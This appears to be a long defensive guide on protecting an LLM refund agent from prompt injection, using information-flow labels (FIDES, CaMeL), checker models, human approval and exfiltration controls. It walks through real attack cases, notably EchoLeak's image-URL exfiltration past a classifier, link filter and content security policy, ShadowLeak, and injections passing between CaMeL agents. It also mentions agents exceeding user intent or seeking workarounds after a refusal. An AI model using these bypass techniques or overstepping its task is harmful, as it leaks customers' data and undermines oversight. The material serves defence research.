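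AWS's documentation describes several technical limits, according to Dickson's account in CBINEWS. The analysis assumes that each tool accurately reports what it did, so the proof doesn't cover a faulty identity check that returns "verified". Greenlight can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on refunds marked "goodwill" might not apply to "good-will". Some checks are inconclusive. The permission analysis covers only the gateway and runtime that the customer names, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different gateway.

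The last of these is the most serious for a large company. One team might prove its refund rules correct while another team's older gateway gives access to the same payment system without any rules. The proof would still be valid, but it would not stop an attacker from using the older gateway.

Bellamkonda also considers agent actions that no rule covers. The default refusal blocks the use of a new tool or network address, but a new use of a permitted tool will probably go through. For example, the agent could use the reply tool to promise a customer a free kettle.

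The photograph requirement would be a good first thing for the shop to prove. The shop could write a rule that the agent may not refund a breakage until a photo-checking tool has found a picture, and Greenlight could then try to show that no sequence of calls avoids the rule. The rule would stop a customer who asks the agent to skip the check, but not one who attaches a picture of somebody else's broken kettle, unless the tool can tell the difference.

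## Tracking untrusted data through a task

A rule that caps refunds at €50 treats a €45 request the same way whether the amount came from the order database or from a stranger's email. Information-flow control instead labels data by where it came from and who may see it, carries the labels through the agent's work, and blocks actions that the labels don't allow. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and several groups have recently adapted it to agents.

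### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted. A shop's refund policy is trusted if only managers can edit it, and a customer's email is untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the data. It can also have two values, public and secret, but a list of permitted readers is more useful to a shop that holds many customers' records.

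When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything that derives partly from untrusted data is untrusted. With reader lists, only people on both lists may see the result:

$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose only Anna and the shop's staff may read Anna's order, and only Ben and the staff may read Ben's. Only the staff may then read a text that draws on both orders, so the agent can't send it to either customer.

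A tool can trace which inputs affected a result in an ordinary program, but nobody can do this reliably for text that a language model writes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give the model's output the combined label of everything in its input. Once the model has read one untrusted email, every tool call it writes is also labelled untrusted, which is usually called tainting.

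Code outside the model then checks the labels before each tool call. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for consequential actions, such as refunds, a call goes ahead only if the decision to make it and all the values in it are trusted. Their rule for messages requires that every recipient may read everything in the message:

$$\text{recipients} \subseteq \text{readers}(\text{message})$$

The message rule alone doesn't stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal. Neither rule depends on recognising an attack, and nor does the €50 cap.

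### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft called their design FIDES. Microsoft still listed it as research in July 2025, then released a version on 20 May 2026 in Agent Framework, its open-source library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the example, an attacker files a report whose text tells the agent to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment.

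1. The tool that fetches the report labels it untrusted and public.
2. FIDES stores the text outside the main model's input and gives the model only a reference to it, such as a variable name.
3. If the agent needs something from the text, such as a summary, FIDES sends it to a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools. An injection can fool the quarantined model, but all it can change is the answer, which stays untrusted.
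4. Before a tool runs, FIDES compares the labels of everything the main model has read with what the tool accepts. A tool that changes files can refuse untrusted data, and a tool that posts publicly can refuse private data.
5. If the labels don't fit, FIDES blocks the call. The developer can choose to have it ask a person for approval instead.

In Microsoft's walk-through, the developer has switched off the hiding in step 2, so the main model reads the injection and opens the password file as instructed. The file's contents are labelled "private", so the check blocks the public comment even though the model has followed the injection.

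Microsoft calls FIDES experimental, and developers have to add it to the agent's code. They also have to label each data source, because FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default. If the shop installs FIDES but forgets to label its inbox, customers' emails count as trusted and the integrity check blocks nothing. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default.

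The announcement is also unclear about tools with no limits. It says that FIDES blocks the agent from posting a comment while any untrusted content is in scope, but the sample code gives the comment tool only a confidentiality limit. The tool that opens files has no limit, and it runs after the agent has read the attacker's report. Developers should explicitly set every tool that moves money or changes records to reject untrusted data.

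The research design supports finer labels that list who may read the data, whereas Microsoft describes three levels for the released version: public, private and user identity. With those levels alone, Anna's order and Ben's would both be private, and the check couldn't stop the agent from sending Ben's details to Anna, so the shop would still need a search that returns only one customer's records.

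The research design also considers the type of answer the quarantined model gives. A policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction. The released version instead treats everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted. The looser treatment could be risky for a refund agent. If a "yes" to "Did the kettle arrive broken?" leads straight to a refund, an attacker can get one by controlling that single answer.

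### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but can't call tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a Python program, using only the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools. For the shop, the program might look like this:

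```
email    = read_next_email()
order_no = quarantined(email, "Which order is this about?")
order    = find_order(customer_id, order_no)
if photo_on_file(order) and order.price <= 50:
    issue_refund(order, order.price)
reply    = quarantined([email, order], "Write a short answer")
send_reply(customer_id, reply)
```

The customer number comes from the login. A special interpreter runs the program, records which data each value depends on, and can check every tool call against a policy.

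The plan is fixed before anyone opens the email, so an injection can't add a step to it. If the email contains an instruction to send a copy of the customer list, the program has no step that would fetch one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still influence which planned branch runs. It can also change values, such as the order number or the wording of the reply, and CaMeL needs policies on tool calls to control those values.

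### What the two designs cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with injections planted in the data. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. None succeeded against FIDES with its label checks on, or against a simple agent that had the checks but didn't hide any text. FIDES let 21 through when its checks were off. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text mainly keeps the model's input trusted so that the agent can get more done. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

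| Tasks | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES (checks and hidden text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because most of its tools may act on untrusted data as long as no secrets get out. The checks alone did not reduce task completion there, but GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to prevent. The results come from old models and research code, so they are better evidence about the design than about the 2026 release.

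CaMeL originally completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. Later tests found larger losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with five models. Putting CaMeL on each agent cut completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had set no policies on tool calls, which can also reduce completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four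 of the five models tested.

These studies used different models, tasks and settings, so their results can't be combined into one figure. Even so, a loss of seven points looks optimistic for a live agent.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result revealed the need for another step that the program didn't include. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued with the wrong data. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the model has to write the code that reads a tool's output before seeing any of that output.

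The shop may lose less than these averages suggest, because emails about broken goods are similar. If one program handles most of them, a developer can write and test it once, and no model has to plan anything.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. They set an agent that must follow the policy against an undefended agent that may do anything, whereas in practice many products ask a person to approve every consequential action. The paper therefore counts the tasks that agents finish without any approval. On AgentDojo, with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for such actions finished 24% of tasks without it. Adding label checks raised this to 36%, and FIDES reached 50%. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the model about the labels and policies so that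 it can plan around them, reached 59%.

This is a good argument for a shop whose employees now approve every refund, because labels would let some refunds go through without their approval. It is weaker for a shop that hoped to handle refunds without employees, because they would still have to approve some.

### Gaps in the guarantees

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both treated the text as untrusted. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as trusted, as it would any user's request, and wrote a plan that included emailing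 the data to an outside address.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of hidden values, and it refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by about another three percentage points in the maintenance tests. The set of attacks was fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the low rates are weaker evidence than the explanation of how the flaw arises. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeLs exploited that flaw. If the shop's agent hands work to another agent, the labels have to be passed on with the text.

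Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking within a single agent. For example, a program might set a flag to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the flag as secret, because a secret determined its value. When the balance is high, the program skips that line and the flag stays public, although its value reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL also uses ordinary code that doesn't track labels to retry failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so someone who can cause enough retries could extract the secret one bit at a time.

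These leaks are probably harder to exploit than a plain injection, but a system that offers a guarantee should not have them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse, and proposes a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions. Garby and colleagues went further and built a language in which every value carries a label, with machine-checked proofs about how information can flow. An agent they wrote in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

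### One refund, label by label

Anna writes that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for €45 back.

1. The harness fetches the email through a tool and labels it untrusted. Both FIDES and CaMeL normally trust the user's request, so a harness that passes the email to the model as the request would defeat them. The request has to be the shop's own, for example to handle the next email under the refund rules.
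2. A quarantined model extracts the order number and the amount. Both are untrusted, because they came from the email.
3. Suppose the agent now requests a refund of €45, using the amount from the email. The email has tainted the amount, so the check blocks the call or sends it to an employee, even though €45 happens to be correct.
4. The shop can avoid this by taking the amount from its own records. Code looks up Anna's orders with the customer number from the login. Nothing from the email enters this search, so the prices it returns stay trusted.
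5. Code confirms that order 1182 is one of Anna's and then treats the number as trusted. Deliberately upgrading a label in this way is called endorsement. It is reasonable here because the email can now only choose between Anna's own orders.
6. The decision to give a refund is still tainted, because the agent is considering one only because Anna asked. The shop has to decide which facts justify a refund without an employee, such as a photograph on file and no earlier refund for the same item. If ordinary code checks these facts for every order that a customer complains about, the email only starts the check. Cases that the code can't decide go to a person.
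7. The reply draws on Anna's email and Anna's order, and Anna may read both, so it can go out. If an injection had brought Ben's order into the text, only staff could read the result, and a system with reader lists would block the reply.

The refund amount can come from several places, and its source determines what the check does.

| Source of the amount | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's email | Untrusted | Blocked, or sent for approval |
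| A quarantined model's summary of the email | Untrusted | Blocked, or sent for approval |
| An order note that may contain a customer's words | Untrusted | Blocked, or sent for approval |
| The price in Anna's order record, found through the login | Trusted | Allowed if the decision to refund is trusted too |
| An employee who has checked the order | Trusted | Allowed if the decision to refund is trusted too |

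An employee can also endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the employee endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without stopping for approval each time. This saves time with a colleague's email but is dangerous with a stranger's, because the agent will also trust any planted sentence the employee overlooks. The shop's employees should endorse a single fact, such as the amount, and leave the rest of the email untrusted.

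### Where labels stop helping

Labels work best when the agent knows what to do before it reads anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues classed over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right next step depends on what a tool returns. Injections also work best on these tasks. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Against an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, 87.5% of their fixed attacks succeeded when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in some outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two more closely specified groups. Much of an inbox agent's work falls into the most vulnerable group. Label checks can make that work safe, but largely by refusing it or passing it to a person.

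In FIDES, one untrusted text in the main model's input makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it, so an agent in a long conversation can end up unable to do anything important. Microsoft is considering narrower labels that cover single messages, or labels that expire when the framework condenses old text. The shop can limit the problem by starting a new session for each email, but it then needs to keep its refund totals somewhere else.

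Tracking depends on correct labels, and order notes are easy to mislabel as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn against this because it dilutes the guarantee. Any attack that the classifier missed would then be labelled trusted. Tool descriptions count as trusted in both designs, so labels don't protect against a malicious description.

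Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what happens when tracking fails. Their agent had strict fixed rules, plus a human reviewer for actions that followed untrusted input. With perfect tracking, the average harm from a fully compromised model was about 0.2 on a scale of 10. As tracking got worse, harm rose only to 0.69, the same level as with the fixed rules alone. The reviewers and the harm scale were invented, so the numbers mean little by themselves, but they illustrate why the shop should keep its €50 cap and daily limit after adding labels.

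Finally, an attack can change what the agent says without causing any forbidden action. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Later steps then follow the plan but use the wrong content. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on real models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their strictest rules let 8% of attacks through. In all of these, the agent wrote a false pressure reading into a report it was allowed to write.

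In the refund agent, the quarantined model might describe a late parcel as a broken one, or write a reply that promises Anna a free kettle. Anna is allowed to read the whole reply, so the confidentiality check won't stop it. The shop could use fixed templates for any promises and let the model write the rest. But if Anna lies about the kettle, the labels will correctly show that the claim came from a customer, and the shop will still have to decide whether to believe it.

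## Checking risky actions with a second model or a person

Fixed rules and labels don't settle every decision. When Anna asks for €45 back, code can confirm the price and that the order is hers, but it may not be able to tell whether a refund is the right response to her email. The shop can leave that decision to an employee or to a second model that checks each tool call before it runs.

### Microsoft's task adherence control

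Task adherence compares what an agent is about to do with what the user asked for. In an example from Microsoft, a customer asks a support agent how much data they have used this month, and the agent prepares a tool call that would change their data plan. Task adherence flags the call because the customer only asked for information. Unlike an injection filter, it doesn't need to recognise the text that misled the agent, so it can also catch mistakes the agent makes without being attacked.

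The harness sends the control a list of the agent's tools and the conversation so far, including tool results and the proposed call. The control returns true with a short explanation if it detects a risk, and false otherwise. If the shop calls the control from its own code, the harness has to hold the tool call until the result arrives, then block it or pass it to a person if the control detected a risk. On Foundry, Microsoft also lets customers block misaligned calls through a guardrail at the tool-call stage.

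Microsoft announced the control in October 2025 and still listed it as a preview in its documentation six months later (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has tested it on English text, warns that quality may vary in other languages, and gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. Inputs of more than 100,000 characters produce an error. If the harness allows a call when the check returns an error, a very long email could bypass the check, so the harness should hold the call instead.

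For the refund agent, the result depends on what the shop submits as the user's request. If it submits the customer's email, the refund will match the request even if the customer is lying. The shop could instead submit its own instruction to handle the next email under the refund rules, and supply the email as a tool result. The control would then have a better standard to check the refund against, but the instruction is so broad that most refunds based on false claims would match it too.

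### Amazon's security-threat check

Amazon's session-aware security-threat check looks for signs of a known threat, such as a connection to a malicious address, instead of comparing the call with the request. It suits an agent that runs commands or browses the web, but it can miss a false refund, which shows no sign of a known threat.

Its test for calls that break a security principle might cover some refunds, but according to AiSeek, Amazon's announcement doesn't list the principles. If the check flags a refund, the shop should ask an employee, not the user, to confirm it.

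### AttriGuard: repeating the step without the commands

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test what caused a tool call. Their idea is that a legitimate call follows from the user's request, while an injected call depends on a command in something the agent read. If the command loses its force, the injected call should disappear. They define the effect of outside text on a call $c$ as

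$$\text{effect}(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{original text}) - \log p(c \mid \text{text without its commands})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent makes the call. The effect is near zero if the agent would have made the call anyway. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the step twice.

1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it.
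2. A second model rewrites everything the agent has read from outside. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "refund order 1182" becomes "the text says that order 1182 should be refunded". A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives.
3. The agent's own model chooses again, with the rewritten text and the same record of earlier actions.
4. If it makes the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it uses the same tool with different values, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the task. If it doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's request.

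He and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with four models and four kinds of fixed attack, and none of the attacks succeeded. On Llama 3.3, the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% without a defence and 37% with CaMeL. The second run raised the average time per task from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama and from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a delay that is acceptable for email.

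An automated attacker with full knowledge of AttriGuard then had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%), while three other defences on Gemini failed in 30 to 82% of cases. With so few cases, AttriGuard's real failure rate could easily be twice as high. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes.

All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, which left no command for AttriGuard to remove, and the agent treated the visit as a reasonable part of its task.

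A false refund claim would probably get through in the same way. If a customer falsely writes that a kettle arrived broken, the rewritten text still reports a broken kettle and says the customer wants a refund, so the agent makes the same tool call again. The AttriGuard paper excludes cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action, and much of an inbox agent's work comes close to that. AttriGuard would be more useful against an email telling the agent to send out other customers' details, since nothing in the shop's task calls for that.

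### Keeping the attacker's text away from the checker

A checking model is also a language model, so the text it reads can mislead it. Task adherence reads tool results, which an attacker may have written, and the agent's messages, which an injection may have shaped. In tests of AttriGuard, some attack texts contained instructions for the rewriting model to leave them unchanged. These attempts failed, and He and colleagues think this is because the checking models have short inputs and narrow tasks.

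Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter separation. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a second model approves or blocks its riskier actions. This checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them, and removes the agent's explanations because they could contain arguments for a bad action if the agent has been misled. Without this text, the checker can't determine where a value came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

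Anthropic also runs the check when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent's instructions would otherwise look like a user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited this flaw in teams of CaMeL agents.

This design doesn't transfer directly to the refund agent, because the user's message is the attacker's email. The shop would have to hide the email too, and give the checker the shop's own instruction, the proposed refund and facts from its records. A quarantined model could add the type of complaint, chosen from a fixed list, so that an attacker could influence only that choice. But a checker that reads so little can do little more than a policy rule, and showing it more of the email to improve its judgement would also give the attacker more ways to mislead it.

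### How often a second model is wrong

Anthropic's checker makes a quick first pass that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower second pass that reconsiders the blocked actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also increased the share of dangerous actions that got through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

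In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A refund checker could make the same mistake if a customer writes that a colleague has already approved the refund.

Anthropic later commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the checker, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of a checker is clearer in Codex, whose reviewing mode reduced the attack success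 rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

A second model can stop many bad actions, but these tests cover coding agents, whose users are normally honest. None of them measures how well a second model handles a dishonest customer trying to get money.

### Approval rates and fatigue

An employee can notice that a photograph shows the wrong model of kettle, but people approve nearly everything when requests are frequent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look harder at larger, less frequent decisions.

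Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. At some point in each task, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Other research found better but still poor results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40% (96 of 238) of the actions that exceeded the agent's task. Letting people write their own rules for what needs approval didn't help. In the study's initial sample, those rules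 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval.

Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

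Attackers may exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker could send the shop dozens of dull but valid complaints before the malicious one.

### What the approver should see

In 31 of the file-damage reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. It typically showed a command without its effects, so a routine-looking line could start a script that did almost anything. The shop's employee would have the same problem if shown only an order number and an "Approve" button.

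The security company Checkmarx found that an attacker could also forge what approval dialogs displayed, so that a user would agree to something other than what the dialog appeared to describe. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports demonstrations on Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The forgery can start with an indirect injection that reaches the agent long before the dialog appears.

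The shop should therefore build the screen with ordinary code. The code should take the amount and recipient from the actual tool call, and the price, photograph and earlier refunds from the shop's records. It should show the customer's email in a separate box, as plain text, labelled as written by an outsider. It should leave out the agent's own summary, because that could come from an injection.

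Earlier actions also matter because several permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links related actions and shows their combined effect, instead of listing them by time. For the shop, the screen might show that this refund would be the customer's fourth this month and bring their total to €180. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, since an employee can correct a wrong order note later but may never recover a refund.

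An employee reviewing an agent's action needs to be able to change it as well as approve or reject it. Bedrock Agents, Amazon's older service, offered yes-or-no confirmation and a second option that returned control to a person, who could change the values before the action ran. For example, an employee could reduce a refund from €45 to €30 without making the agent start again.

The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers, which should never count as approval. The harness can tell the customer that a person is looking at the request and move it to another employee after, say, four working hours. An approval should cover one order and one amount, and expire after a day. Before paying, the refund function should check the order again, because someone may have refunded it in the meantime.

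After a refusal, the agent may look for another way to reach the same result. For example, if an employee rejects a refund, the agent might offer a voucher instead. To prevent this, the harness should withdraw every tool that can give away money until the agent has finished handling that email. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent try a safer approach after a block, but stops it after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

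### Reviewing 2,000 actions a day

The shop receives about 3,300 emails a day, and about 170 of them lead to a refund. If fixed templates cover slightly under half of the replies, about 2,000 actions a day could still do harm: 170 refunds and 1,830 replies in the model's own words. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, or more than two employees' working days.

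*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Microsoft's view that people should review only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. The shop could give each action a risk score, based on the amount, the customer's history, a flag from a second model or a label showing that the amount came from an email, and send only the 2% of actions with the highest scores to an employee.

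| What employees review | Actions a day | Time at 30 seconds each | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refunds and model-written replies | 2,000 | 16 h 40 min | Nothing |
| All refunds | 170 | 1 h 25 min | All replies |
| The riskiest 2% | 40 | 20 min | Anything that looks ordinary |
| The riskiest 2% and 20 others at random | 60 | 30 min | Most actions that look ordinary |

With only 40 actions to check, the employee could spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Five minutes is enough time to open the photograph and read the order history.

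But selecting actions by risk score misses attacks that resemble normal business. A €45 refund for a kettle scores low because the shop issues many like it, and an attacker who learns which sums trigger a review will stay below them. The score also misses a false promise in an otherwise routine reply. Review stops an attack only if the score flags it and the employee then catches it, so the two catch rates multiply. If the top 2% contains 60% of the attacks (an invented figure) and the employee catches 60% of those, review stops only 36% of attacks. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, it would stop about 8%.

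Random checks help find attacks that the score misses. If 2% of the ordinary-looking actions were attacks, a daily sample of 20 would have an 87% chance of including at least one within five days. If there were only two such attacks a day, it would take about seven weeks on average for one to appear in the sample. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding widespread problems but unlikely to stop a single theft.

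Based on the table, a shop of this size would probably do better to review every refund. This covers all the direct payments and, at 30 seconds per refund, takes less than an hour and a half a day. The shop should divide the 170 refunds among several people so that nobody reviews more than 50 in a row.

### The case for approval, and against relying on it

Human approval is worthwhile when a decision depends on something code can't check and a mistake is hard to reverse. An employee may recognise a photograph copied from a catalogue, or remember that the carrier damaged a whole delivery last week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though auto mode did better than its testers. Anthropic said in an earlier post that auto mode is better than no checks but may be worse than careful review of every action.

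Careful review is hard to sustain, though, and the measured catch rates are far too low for a company to assume that its employees will be as attentive on the hundredth request as on the first. Approval also adds cost and delay for honest customers, and an employee can be deceived by the same story that deceived the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off in which asking less often reduces fatigue, but options such as "always allow" widen what the agent can do unsupervised.

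For the refund agent, fixed limits should come first, because a €50 cap works as well on the thousandth request as on the first. Rules like those Greenlight checks also don't need an approver for each call. A second model can then hold calls that don't fit the shop's instruction. If it matched the 0.4% false positive rate of Anthropic's checker, it would hold about eight harmless actions a day. Employees would review those along with the refunds, and if they miss a bad refund, the shop can lose at most €50 on it.

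## Closing the routes by which data can leave

The €50 cap limits the loss from a bad refund, but nothing similar limits a leak, because nobody can take back customers' names and addresses once an attacker has them. Closing every route out would remove one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the refund agent has to answer customers. The shop can therefore close only the routes it doesn't need and restrict what the agent sends in its replies.

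### Images, links and other exits

The least obvious way for data to leave is through an image, the route GeminiJack used. When a chat window or email program displays a reply, it requests any image in the reply from the address the model wrote, and the request sends out any private data in that address. This involves no tool call, so a gateway in front of the tools can't catch it. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if someone clicks it.

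Microsoft also lists tool calls, such as writing to a public code repository, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns something from whether the agent acts. If injected instructions make an agent reply only when a certain customer has an open order, the attacker can infer from any reply that the order exists, whatever the reply contains.

| Route | Control | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
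| Images in a reply | Display rules that load no outside images, or only those from listed sites | A listed site that forwards requests elsewhere |
| Links in a reply | Code that removes links, or keeps only those to listed sites | Unusual link formats; a listed site that has changed hands |
| Web requests | No web tool, or an allowlist of destinations | Listed sites that forward requests; traffic from the provider's own servers |
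| Email | Code that sets the recipient | Images in the message; private data in a reply to the right person |
| Other tool calls, including writes to shared records | Data-loss-prevention checks on the values; limits on who can read the record | Encoded or reworded data; people who gain access later |
| Code in a sandbox | Network access turned off | Flaws in the sandbox; files that leave it |

The customer can also put the agent and its tools on a private network with a firewall as its only way out. The firewall blocks any destination that isn't on an approved list, but it doesn't block requests that start outside that network, such as those from the laptop that displays the reply.

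Requests can also start on the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that targeted users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent visit a web address containing data from the inbox. The request came from the service, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and devices might have no trace of it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

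The simplest display rule is to show no links. Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business this way, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Employees can no longer click through to a source, but the rule avoids the risk of errors in a list of safe sites.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a way for an outsider to steal data from it by sending one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents. It then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information into the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically.

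Four defences stood in the way. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains why each failed.

1. An injection classifier should have stopped the email before the model read it. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, so they looked like ordinary business email. Ravia adds that good training data for these classifiers is scarce, because an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language.
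2. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company. The code that did this recognised the usual way of writing them, but the display software also accepted less common ways.
3. The web page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft domains were, and one Teams service among them would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's service contacted the attacker.
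4. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee. The injected instructions kept it from naming the email.

Neither the link removal nor the image list guaranteed that data could not leave, although both were ordinary code, which people tend to trust more than a classifier. The link removal depended on developers knowing every way to write a link, and the image list depended on them knowing what every listed site would do with a request.

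Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own hosted service. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025) found no sign of attacks outside the researchers' tests. Microsoft was probably well placed to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its service.

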